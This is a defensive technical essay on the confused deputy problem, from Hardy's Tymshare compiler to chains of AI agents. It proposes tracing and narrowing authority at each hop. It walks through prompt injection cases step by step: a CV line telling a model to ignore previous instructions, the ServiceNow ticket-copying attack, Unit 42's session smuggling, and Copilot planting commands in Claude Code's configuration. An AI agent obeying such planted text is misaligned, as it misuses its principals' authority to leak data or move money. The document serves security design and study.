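# The confused deputy problem in chains of AI agents, and limiting authority at each hop

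## What a confused deputy is

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and ends up using it for someone who lacks that authority. Authority here means the ability to use a resource, such as reading a file or moving money out of an account. The problem dates back to the time-shared computers of the 1970s and has returned with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with their own permissions. Agents take requests from people and other agents, read text written by strangers, and pass work on to further agents. Somebody has to decide how much authority goes with the work at each handover.

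### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. When users ran it, they could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the engineers had given the compiler a privilege called the "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL, and one user came across that file's name.

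1. The user ran the compiler, as every user could.
2. The user gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for debugging output. Typing a file name takes no permission.
3. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. The license covered the whole directory, so the check passed.
5. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

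Every check passed, as it should have under the system's rules, but the system never checked whether this user could write to BILL.

Hardy finds no line of code to blame. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the code was older than that directory, and someone with proper access to it might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the engineers added the license, and to notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

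The underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The user lent it their own authority for writing the debugging output, and the license gave it authority over SYSX for writing the statistics. In the accident, the file name came from the user, but the permission to write to that file came from the license. When the compiler asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using or for what purpose.

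*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on authority in distributed systems and AI agents, generalizes the story into a definition based on privileges. A privilege is an object paired with a right over it, such as (BILL, write). A confused deputy occurs when the user lacks the privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. These conditions are a useful first screen, but they are too broad, because the compiler's ordinary record-keeping meets all four and is not an attack. The user cannot write to STAT, but the compiler can, and it does so because the user ran it. Deputies exist largely to do things that their users could not do directly, so a rule like "never do more than the user could" breaks useful programs. A full definition also needs the purpose for which the deputy holds the privilege, which is much harder to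 write down.

Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file under the user's authority, and an attempt to write to BILL would fail. This fixed the compiler, but other applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had kinds of authority unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file were already unwieldy. The last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

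### Access lists and capabilities

When the compiler opened BILL, its license applied automatically, without the compiler selecting it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

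Systems of this kind usually use access lists, each of which belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. A capability is an unforgeable reference, held by a program, that identifies one resource and permits the program to use it. In a mailing-list thread about the *Myths* paper, Bill Frantz (2015) explains that a program can get a capability only by starting out with it, receiving it from another program, or creating the thing it refers to. All the program can do with a capability is use it or pass it on.

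These rules prevent the accident. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would give it a capability to one of their own files, and the compiler would use the first capability for statistics and the second for debugging. A user who cannot write to BILL has no capability to it that they could give the compiler. A Unix file descriptor, the handle that a program gets to an open file, is similar to a capability. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, fixes the compiler with a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which then needs no file name.

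Miller and colleagues argue that access lists cannot do the same, because an access list is kept with the resource and points to the permitted users. A program that wants the resource therefore needs a separate way to refer to it, such as a file name. Because the name and the permission come separately, the program can combine a name from one party with a permission from another. Miller and colleagues call the missing property "no designation without authority". They concede that a deputy with separate capabilities can still go wrong. If it tries each capability until one works, it is no safer than Hardy's compiler, so it has to keep track of what each one is for. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities do not prevent every such attack.

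### What defenders of access lists answer

One answer is that Unix solved the problem long ago with setuid, which lets a program run under a different user's authorization. Markowitz (2003) describes this answer in *User and Process Identity in Access Control*, a student paper that sets out the debate. The compiler would run as the user while it wrote the user's file, so the attempt to write to BILL would fail. This is the same as Hardy's change of hats, and it works only if the compiler's author remembers to make the change. Markowitz also reports an objection from Shapiro, who co-wrote *Myths*, that setuid fails in more complex cases with more than two parties, and notes that Shapiro gives no example.

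Jerry Leichter, on the same mailing list as Frantz, complained that the *Myths* paper compares improved capabilities with unimproved access lists. The VMS operating system, for example, could check an access list attached to the running program as well as the one attached to the file. Leichter also gave an example that suits lists better, a file open only to people who currently work in Area 51. A list can check that condition each time someone tries to open the file, whereas someone has to withdraw a person's capability when they leave. Ben Laurie (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that a capability system would put code in front of the file to hold the capability and decide on each request. His reply is fair, though he comes close to admitting that a policy about people needs a list somewhere.

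A better answer changes what the access list checks. *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (Abadi, Birrell and Wobber, 2005) replaces the bare user name with a record of the user and each program that led to the request. If Andrew logs in, starts a command shell and runs the program cat, the file system checks the identity "/bin/login @ /users/andrew + /bin/bash + /bin/cat" against a pattern in the access list. On Hardy's system, the list for STAT could admit the compiler whoever ran it, while the list for BILL left the compiler out. This would protect the billing records, but a user could still make the compiler write to STAT by naming it as the debugging file, because the request would carry the same identity as the compiler's own record-keeping. Hardy had warned that STAT needs protection too. The design allows a program to take on a named role before it acts, and a separate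 role for statistics would close the gap, but the compiler would then have to switch hats again.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, now uses a version of this commercially. Its documentation page *The confused deputy problem* describes a hypothetical firm, Example Corp, that monitors many customers' accounts. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that Example Corp can take on, and tells Example Corp the role's name. Because the name isn't secret, a second customer can submit it too, and Example Corp would then open the first customer's account on the second customer's behalf. To prevent this, Example Corp assigns each customer an identifier and includes it in every request to use a role on that customer's behalf. If the first customer's role accepts only 12345, a request that Example Corp makes for the second customer fails because it carries 67890.

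So "cannot" holds only for access lists that check just who is calling. A list that also checks on whose behalf the call is made can prevent much of the problem, if it gets that information from a trustworthy source. Abadi and colleagues could rely on one operating system to record every program start, and they left distributed systems for later. In the Example Corp case, the information comes from the deputy, which has to attach the right identifier every time.

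### Agents, tools and planted text

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's tool calls. A tool is any function the program offers the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or making a payment. An agent can become a confused deputy in nearly the same way as the compiler. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work, but the employee does not, so the agent is a confused deputy if it runs the query.

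Language models add a weakness that the compiler did not have. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Database software can process commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. On this view, designers should assume the confusion will happen and use ordinary software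 outside the model to limit the consequences.

Someone who plants text for an agent to read has much more reach than Hardy's user, who controlled only one file name. They can influence which tool the agent calls and what it asks the tool to do, without even having an account on the system. The agent's own user may well hold the permission needed for that action, and then a check against the user's rights passes. David C cites a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes.

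### The vocabulary of OAuth

Programs on the internet commonly carry delegated authority as tokens, under a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 2012 version, gives the example of a person who wants a budgeting service to see their bank transactions without giving it their password. The person logs in at the bank's authorization server, which issues tokens and decides what goes into them. The server gives the budgeting service an access token, a credential that shows what the service may do. The service presents the token to the resource server, which holds the transactions and checks the token before releasing them.

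A token's scope is the set of named permissions it carries, such as permission to read transactions but not to make payments. Its audience is the service that should accept it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a specification for connecting agents to tools, requires tool servers to check that each token was meant for them. A plain bearer token works for whoever holds it, while a sender-constrained token works only if the sender also proves that it is the rightful holder.

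In Miller and colleagues' terms, a token like this is a key, not a full capability. A program has to present it, so its authority is not ambient. But a scope such as "read invoices" does not specify an invoice; the request names it separately, and the name may come from someone else. An agent that tries each of its tokens until one works is in the same position as the deputy with the key ring.

### Several deputies in a row

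Suppose a user asks an assistant agent to settle the month's supplier invoices. The assistant passes the job to an invoice agent, which reads the invoices and asks a payments agent to pay them, and the payments agent calls the bank. This sequence, from the user to the service that finally acts, is a delegation chain, and each handover is a hop. Now suppose one invoice contains planted text with a different account number, and the invoice agent copies that number into its request. The payments agent receives a well-formed request from an agent it normally works for, and has seen neither the invoice nor the user's message. The bank receives a valid token from the payments agent. Every check passes, as at Tymshare, but here there are several checks, and each covers only the request from the previous party.

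*ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, argues that access lists cannot decide correctly when more than two parties are involved, because the messages between the parties do not retain the information the decision needs. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) says that capabilities also have a problem. They can deal with a single call, but a program in a longer sequence may hold several unrelated authorities at once. The paper's test is whether the privilege a program uses was part of the authority the original request started with. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats every agent that acts for a chain of others as a potential confused deputy, and would limit each to the authority that everyone in the chain has in common. Applied strictly, that limit would also have prevented Hardy's compiler from writing its statistics.

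If the payments agent sends the bank its own token, the bank gets no information about the user. If it forwards a token that the user gave the assistant, the bank can tell whose money is at stake, but each agent along the way has held a token it could use for anything in the token's scope. The payments agent can also trade the token it received for a new one suited to the next hop, which is called token exchange.

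## Tracing a request to find where authority widens

A system may handle tokens differently at different hops, so anyone who wants to limit authority along the chain first has to find out how each hop handles them now. A trace is a table that records this, with one row for each hop from the user to the service that finally acts. The information comes from the system's configuration, code and logs.

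### What to record at each hop

Every row needs the same entries:

- who asked for the action, meaning the user, the agent that made the request for them, and the author of any text the agent had read by then
- whose credential the request carries
- the credential's scope, audience and expiry time
- who checks the request, and what exactly they check

It is easy to forget to record who wrote the text, because that person does not appear in any token. With AI agents, this entry can matter most because of prompt injection.

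Several of the other entries come from tokens. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for token exchange, describes tokens with named fields. The "sub" field identifies the subject, on whose behalf the agent makes the request, and "act" identifies the actor, the party making it. The "scope", "aud" and "exp" fields hold the permissions, the audience and the expiry time.

The "act" field may be missing. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, where the agent acts for the user under its own identity, from impersonation, where the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user. Under impersonation, the service's log may contain only the user's name, so the tracer needs the agents' own logs to identify which agents were involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends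 logging each agent's actions, handovers and intermediate outputs, because this information is otherwise split across many agents. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, so that investigators can tell identical copies apart.

An entry under "who asked" is reliable only if the login behind it is secure. TechInformed reported on a flaw, since patched, in ServiceNow's business software that let an attacker with only an employee's email address act as that employee and trigger privileged actions through an AI workflow.

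Once the rows are full, the tracer compares each one with the row above. Authority has widened if a party can do something that the party before it could not. The tracer also records what the task needs at each hop. Any authority beyond that is excess, even if it hasn't widened. If the person whose words led to an action could not have performed it directly, the agent may be a confused deputy. This last test can give false alarms, as it does when Hardy's compiler writes to its statistics file.

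### Ana's request

Ana, an accounts clerk, asks an assistant agent to total one supplier's unpaid invoices. The assistant asks an invoice agent, which asks a reader agent, which calls the invoice store. When Ana signed in, the authorization server issued a token that lasts an hour. It has four scopes (read, write, pay and send), and the invoice store, the payments service and the mail service all accept it. One of the supplier's invoices contains a planted instruction to make a payment.

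Suppose each agent forwards Ana's token unchanged. Jones and colleagues explain that a client requesting several scopes at several services is in effect requesting every scope at every service. Ana's token therefore covers 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of a scope and a service. The reader agent needs only the read scope at the invoice store, so the other 11 pairs are excess.

Twelve is an upper limit because the rule describes what a client asks for, and an authorization server can refuse or grant less. A scope's meaning also depends on the service, so "send" may permit nothing at an invoice store. But the excess includes "pay" at the payments service and "send" at the mail service, which are enough to lose money and leak data. Even the one pair the reader agent needs is broader than the task, because it covers every supplier's invoices and Ana asked about one supplier.

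| Hop | Who asked | Credential | Scope and audience | Pairs needed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to assistant | Ana | Ana's token, one hour | 4 scopes at 3 services | 1 | Authorization server, at sign-in |
| Assistant to invoice agent | Assistant, for Ana | Same token | Same | 1 | Nobody |
| Invoice agent to reader agent | Invoice agent, for Ana | Same token | Same | 1 | Nobody |
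| Reader agent to invoice store | Reader agent, for Ana | Same token | Same | 1 | Invoice store |
| Reader agent to payments service | Author of the planted text | Same token | Same | 0 | Payments service |

The call in the last row happens only if the reader agent's model follows the planted text. The agent then calls the payments service with Ana's token. The token is genuine and unexpired, with the right audience and the scope "pay", so the payments service makes the payment. Checking Ana's own rights would not help, because Ana is allowed to make payments. The only sign of a problem is the entry under "who asked", which the payments service cannot see.

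If the reader agent had held only the one pair it needed, the payments service would have refused the payment. But the reader agent's answer might still have included the planted text, and the invoice agent and the assistant would have read it while holding all 12 pairs. Narrowing the token only at the last hop therefore leaves two other agents that could make the payment.

### How authority grows along the way

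Authority stays the same from top to bottom in Ana's table, but it grows when an agent adds authority of its own. Suppose the invoice agent also has a service account (a login that belongs to a program), which it uses at month-end to correct every department's invoices. If it uses that account for Ana's request, the invoice store checks the account's permissions instead of Ana's, so the limits on hers no longer apply. Hardy's compiler used its license in the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that when several people's requests run through one account, investigators can't tell from the account's name who authorized an action.

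An agent can also get around its limits without a stronger credential by sending a request to another agent that has the permission it lacks. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to accepting such requests, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The first agent can instead configure and launch a new agent that has the missing permission.

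In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated something close to this variant. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* recounts how a hijacked GitHub Copilot could write instructions into the configuration files of another coding agent, Claude Code. The next time Claude Code started, it would load the files and run the attacker's code. A trace that followed only tokens would miss this hop, because Copilot did not need to send Claude Code a token or even a message. The table therefore needs a row wherever one agent can write a file or setting that another agent will act on.

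Authority can also reach the wrong person when a powerful user's session processes a weaker user's text. If an administrator starts an agent that reads something an ordinary user wrote, any action the text prompts the agent to take runs with the administrator's authority. An attack on ServiceNow's agents used this method and also recruited a second agent.

### The ServiceNow attack

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that work on the records in that software. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described an attack that its researcher Aaron Costello had found earlier that year.

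Three defaults made the attack possible. Both language models that customers could select supported agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a task find another that can. Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team and could call on each other. Publishing an agent also made it discoverable. A component called the AiA ReAct Engine handed out tasks, and another, the Orchestrator, searched the team for the most suitable agent.

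Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorized incident tickets after reading their fields. The other managed records and could read, create and update tickets. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's.

1. The low-privileged user filed ticket INC0000002. Its description instructed any agent reading it to copy the description of another ticket, INC0000001, into this one before continuing, and to look for other agents if it could not do so itself.
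2. The administrator set the categorizing agent to work on INC0000002.
3. The categorizing agent read the description and followed it, and the search for help led to the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent read INC0000001 and copied its contents into INC0000002.
5. The low-privileged user opened INC0000002, their own ticket, and read the contents of the one they had no permission to see.

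ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator and to email out the contents of records.

Every row in a trace of this attack shows the administrator's privilege, because Now Assist agents ran with the privilege of whoever started the conversation unless somebody configured them otherwise. The access list on INC0000001 would have blocked the low-privileged user, but it let the agent in because the agent was running with the administrator's privilege. The privilege stayed the same throughout, but the source of the instructions changed. The administrator asked for one ticket to be categorized, and from the third step on the agents followed the low-privileged user's instructions.

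When Costello reported the attack, ServiceNow's security team replied that the behavior was intended. The Hacker News reported that the company updated its documentation to describe the risks of these settings more clearly. Costello told the publication that the cause "isn't a bug in the AI" and blamed the default configuration. Discovery, teams and inherited privilege each worked as ServiceNow had designed them, but its answer is less convincing for the combination, which let a user read a ticket that the company's own access list was meant to protect.

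The attack worked only where agents could use their tools without human approval. AppOmni therefore advises companies to require approval for tools that change records or send email, and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. AppOmni has a commercial interest, since it announced a product for monitoring ServiceNow agents the same month. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

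ServiceNow's current controls narrow authority at more than one hop. The main one is role masking, where a role is a named set of permissions. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, a masked agent runs only with roles that the user has and that an administrator has also approved for that agent. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* sets out the order of the checks, which is close to a ready-made trace:

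1. The system checks the user's roles against the workflow's access list, then removes any roles outside the workflow's mask.
2. It checks the remaining roles against the agent's access list, then removes any outside the agent's mask.
3. It checks what is left against the tool's access list, and some tools can have a mask too.

With masks in place, the set of roles can only shrink. But an administrator can set a workflow or agent to run as an "AI user", an identity with fixed roles and no mask, and ServiceNow notes that this can provide elevated access. If a workflow runs as an AI user and calls a masked agent, the agent gets only the roles that appear in both its mask and the AI user's roles. The person who starts the workflow must pass a check, but their roles no longer limit what the workflow and the agent can do. Masks are compulsory for agents that run with the user's own roles, according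 to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, although an administrator with the right access can tick a box that allows every role.

Role masking would probably have stopped Costello's agent from creating a new administrator, as long as the approved roles did not permit that. It would probably not have stopped the copying. The record-management agent has to read and update tickets to do its job, and the administrator is allowed to do both, so role masking would leave those permissions in place. It does not consider who filed INC0000002. The stricter rule that David C cites would have blocked the copying, because the agent would have had only the ticket author's privileges and the access list would have refused it. That rule would severely limit an agent on a help desk, because it could do no more with a ticket than the person who filed it.

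### Instructions that arrive in a reply

A trace that follows only the requests from the user toward the service can miss instructions that an agent picks up from the replies. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a technique it calls agent session smuggling. It tested the technique on Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different organizations hold a conversation and remember earlier turns. The victim's agent sends an ordinary request to a malicious remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra instructions in the same session, and the victim's agent acts on them. The remote agent then sends the expected answer, which is usually all the user sees. In both of Unit 42's demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one, the research assistant asked a series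 of harmless-looking questions and obtained the financial assistant's instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user had not asked for.

The research assistant didn't need permission to trade because the financial assistant already had it, so narrowing the token sent to the research assistant would not have prevented the purchase. In Ana's chain, a malicious reader agent could similarly tell the invoice agent that it must make a payment before receiving the total. The trace should therefore cover replies as well as requests, at least where the other agent belongs to someone else. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It had not seen the attack in real use and found no flaw in the protocol itself. Its preferred defense is for a person to confirm sensitive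 actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. Signed agent credentials also help against impostors, but not against a trusted agent that an attacker has taken over, because its credentials are still valid.

### What common frameworks check by default

Ana's table has "nobody" under "who checks" for the two hops between agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether popular software for building agents makes those checks. The audit, dated August 2026, covers the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol. Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asked whether the default settings would still restrict the agent to its task. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task does not need,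 and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents, and the paper presents their own authorization broker as a remedy. This gave them a reason to find gaps, so their method for finding them matters.

| What they audited | Method | Threats that the defaults prevent |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None |
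| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 revision | Read the authorization specification | Stolen token, in part |

The evidence is strongest for LangGraph. Dantuluri and Sundi built a working agent in the framework and had a script issue tool calls outside the agent's task, and the calls went through. Using a script was reasonable because they wanted to know whether anything outside the model would stop a bad call. The test does not measure how often an attacker could get a real model to make one. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they looked for authorization controls in the code and found none. This is good evidence about the defaults, but it did not involve an attack.

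The Model Context Protocol did better because its rules tie each token to one server, though they do not require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another. The details of this row are less certain because two of the paper's tables conflict on whether the protocol partly provides for key rotation, revocation and audit records.

Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a small system to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes the token unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and lets the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable because the system was built without any control that could have stopped them. It is still a fair working model of Ana's table.

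None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the audit found a missing feature rather than a bug. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate 2026 audit by D. Mellafe Zuvic that covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, none of these rechecked a model's call with the actual values filled in before running it. A developer who starts from such a framework should expect to write "nobody" for each hop between agents until they add a check. The last hop, to an outside tool, needs the same scrutiny. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which examined 7,973 live Model Context Protocol servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

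## Deciding how much authority each hop gets

A completed trace shows how much authority each hop has. To decide how much it should have, a designer can apply four limits together. A hop gets only the permissions that appear in every one of these sets:

- what the previous hop held
- what the receiving agent may ever do, whoever asks (the agent's ceiling)
- what the user may do
- what the subtask needs

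As a formula, where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common:

next hop's authority = previous hop's authority ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ user's rights ∩ subtask's needs

Each extra limit can remove permissions but never add any. Ana's reader agent is left with permission to read one supplier's unpaid invoices. Sometimes no permissions remain, and then the request should fail. If the system falls back on the agent's own account instead, it breaks the rule by restoring permissions that the limits removed.

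### What each limit prevents

The limits overlap a lot, but dropping one can let through a request that the others don't block. Suppose planted text leads the reader agent to ask a payments agent for a payment. Both the payments agent and Ana are allowed to make payments, and the subtask, as the reader agent describes it, requires one. Only the limit from the previous hop stops the payment, because the reader agent had permission only to read.

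Amazon's cloud, AWS, does not apply this limit when a program takes on a role. According to *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the program gets the role's permissions, and AWS does not evaluate the policies attached to the program's original credentials. The program can also submit a "session policy", which limits it to the permissions that both the role and that policy allow. In one example, a role can list, read, write and delete files in a storage area called productionapp, and a session policy that omits deletion prevents the program from deleting files. But session policies are optional, so a program with little authority can gain more by taking on a role.

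The agent's ceiling matters most when the description of the subtask is wrong or an attacker has influenced it. The reader agent never has a reason to pay anyone, so its ceiling can exclude payments however the task is described. ServiceNow's role masks are ceilings of this kind, but they are coarse. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared ways of restricting an agent that starts with every permission, and weighted each permission by its risk. Ceilings for six departments of an invented company removed 27.9% of the total weight. Adding a classifier, a model that predicts which permissions each task needs, raised this to 84.4%. The measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so the second figure somewhat overstates the classifier's benefit.

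Leaving out the user's rights brings back the case of the employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the remedy in its own systems, where an application acting for a user can do only what both the user and the application are allowed to do. Even if an administrator lets an application update every profile in the organization, each person who runs it can update only the profiles they could update anyway. This limit is worth checking even in a chain that starts from the user's rights and only narrows them, because the user may lose a permission while the task is running, or an agent may use an account of its own.

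The last limit is what the subtask needs. Ana's invoice agent corrects invoices at month-end, so its ceiling includes write permission. Ana has that permission too, and the assistant could also write using her original token. Today the agent only needs to produce a total, and this is the only limit that removes its write permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise proposes that an agent delegating part of a task should grant access only to the resources that part requires.

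How much access a task needs, however, depends on how it is done. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of a report that an agent could draft locally from approved records or produce by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that fit the second plan exactly are still excessive, because the first plan discloses nothing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing all the plans that would do the job well enough, and weighing the access each requires against its cost and the effort it takes from the user. In Ana's case, the invoice store might be able to add up the invoices itself. Then no agent would have to read an invoice, and the planted text would never reach a model.

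### Splitting Ana's token

Suppose Ana also wants the assistant to email the total to her manager. The task now needs the "read" scope at the invoice store and the "send" scope at the mail service.

The obvious request is for one token with both scopes at both services. Under the multiplication rule that Jones and colleagues describe, that token covers four pairs of scope and service. The task cannot use two of them: "send" at the invoice store, which is probably harmless, and "read" at the mail service, which could give access to Ana's mailbox.

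Two tokens, each with one scope at one service, give only the two pairs the task needs. The assistant keeps the mail token and passes on only the authority to read invoices, so the invoice agent has one pair instead of the original 12. Even if it reads the planted text, it can't pay or send email. The assistant can still send email because that is part of its job, and the "send" scope doesn't restrict it to emailing Ana's manager.

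### Permissions finer than a scope

The invoice agent's one pair still covers every supplier. A company could create a scope for each supplier, but the list would soon become unmanageable, and amounts of money would need scopes too.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), provide a better way. Their standard lets a program ask for something like permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. The request contains one or more structured objects. For the reader agent, an object could contain:

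- **type:** invoice access, which determines what other fields the object may have
- **locations:** the invoice store
- **actions:** read
- **datatypes:** unpaid invoices
- **identifier:** supplier 417

Only the type field is required, and a service's designers can add their own fields, such as the permitted recipient of an email. As with scopes, a single object allows every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists "read" and "write" for contacts and photos allows all four combinations, whereas two separate objects can allow only reading contacts and writing photos.

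The program does not have to know every value in advance. In one of the standard's examples, an application asks to read a medical record without knowing the record's number. The user picks the record while approving the request, and the authorization server adds the number to the permission it grants. Ana could choose the supplier from a list in the same way, and no model would have to interpret the supplier's name.

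This takes work, because somebody has to define each type and the resource server has to enforce the details. The authorization server must reject types and fields it does not recognize. This is safe, but programs can have requests rejected because the standard gives them no way to find out how to construct a valid one. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes publishing that information in machine-readable form.

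For a chain of agents, comparing requests is the harder problem. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to tell whether one request is for more or less authority than another. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. An authorization server therefore needs a comparison rule for each type of request before it can confirm that a hop has narrowed authority.

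The alternative is to write the details as rules in a policy language, which a server evaluates when a request arrives. AWS policies, for example, can restrict a permission to the files under one path. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses OpenFGA, an open-source system that decides whether to allow a request by following recorded relationships. In the paper's example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, the agent has a session in the engineering department's area, and the folder it requests belongs to that area. The agent can open the folder as long as Bob may view it, the hour has not run out and the session remains in place. A change in any of these records takes effect at the next check, whereas a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it. However, the system has to keep the records current for every task and consult them for every request.

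With either approach, the restriction has to reach the service that checks it intact. Wei and Xiong trace how it can get lost. A policy allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the credential issued under that policy allows it to send mail, and the service checks only that the credential is valid, so nothing limits the mail to Alice. They conclude that the credential should contain the restriction itself instead of a scope name that stands for it.

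### The rule in formal terms

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, turn narrowing into a precise model. Their system is an enforcement point that keeps a record of every grant and checks every action that moves data. A grant G has seven parts, written G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. For Ana's original request, without the email, the grants could look like this:

| Part of the grant | Assistant | Invoice agent | Reader agent |
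|---|---|---|---|
| h, the holder | Assistant | Invoice agent | Reader agent |
| p, the purpose | invoices | invoices/total | invoices/total/read |
| L, labels of the data it may carry | Supplier 417's invoices | Same | Same |
| O, permitted operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Same | Read, transmit |
| S, permitted destinations | Invoice store, invoice agent, assistant, Ana | Invoice store, invoice agent, assistant | Invoice store, invoice agent |
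| d, further handovers allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| r, whether someone has revoked it | No | No | No |

A holder can create a child grant for another agent only if the child meets five conditions:

1. Its purpose is the same as the parent's or falls within it, as "invoices/total" falls within "invoices".
2. Its labels are all among the parent's labels.
3. Its operations are all among the parent's operations.
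4. Its destinations are all among the parent's destinations.
5. Its number of further handovers is smaller than the parent's.

The parent must also be active and have at least one handover left. The reader agent has none, so it cannot delegate at all.

When an agent proposes an action, the proposal names the agent, a purpose, an operation, a destination and the labels of the data that would move. The enforcement point allows the action if it passes all six parts of this test:

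1. The agent is the holder h of the grant.
2. The purpose of the action falls within p.
3. The operation is in O.
4. Every label on the data is in L.
5. The destination is in S.
6. Nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it in the chain.

If the planted text causes the reader agent to propose a payment, the proposal fails parts 3 and 5, because neither the operation nor the payments service is in the agent's grant. The enforcement point also records, only for auditors, what kind of material influenced the proposal, such as a tool's output or another agent's message. The test's result doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a proposal that follows an instruction from the invoice's author passes if it stays within the grant.

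Wei and Xiong prove that authority cannot grow in a chain built this way. Each grant is within its parent, so the last grant is within the root grant. Their version of the model also lets a grant contain obligations, such as a review that someone must complete first, and a child grant can add obligations but not drop them. The limit on authority holds only if software outside the model verifies every grant and checks every action.

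Of the four limits, though, the five conditions enforce only the one from the previous hop. They reflect Ana's rights and the needs of the subtask only if whoever writes the grants has included them. They set no ceiling on what an agent may hold, because none of them restricts who may hold the child grant, so the assistant could pass nearly everything it has to an unsuitable agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others, and an outside verifier for agents that cannot judge whether another agent is trustworthy. A designer could also add a sixth condition that compares each child grant with its holder's ceiling.

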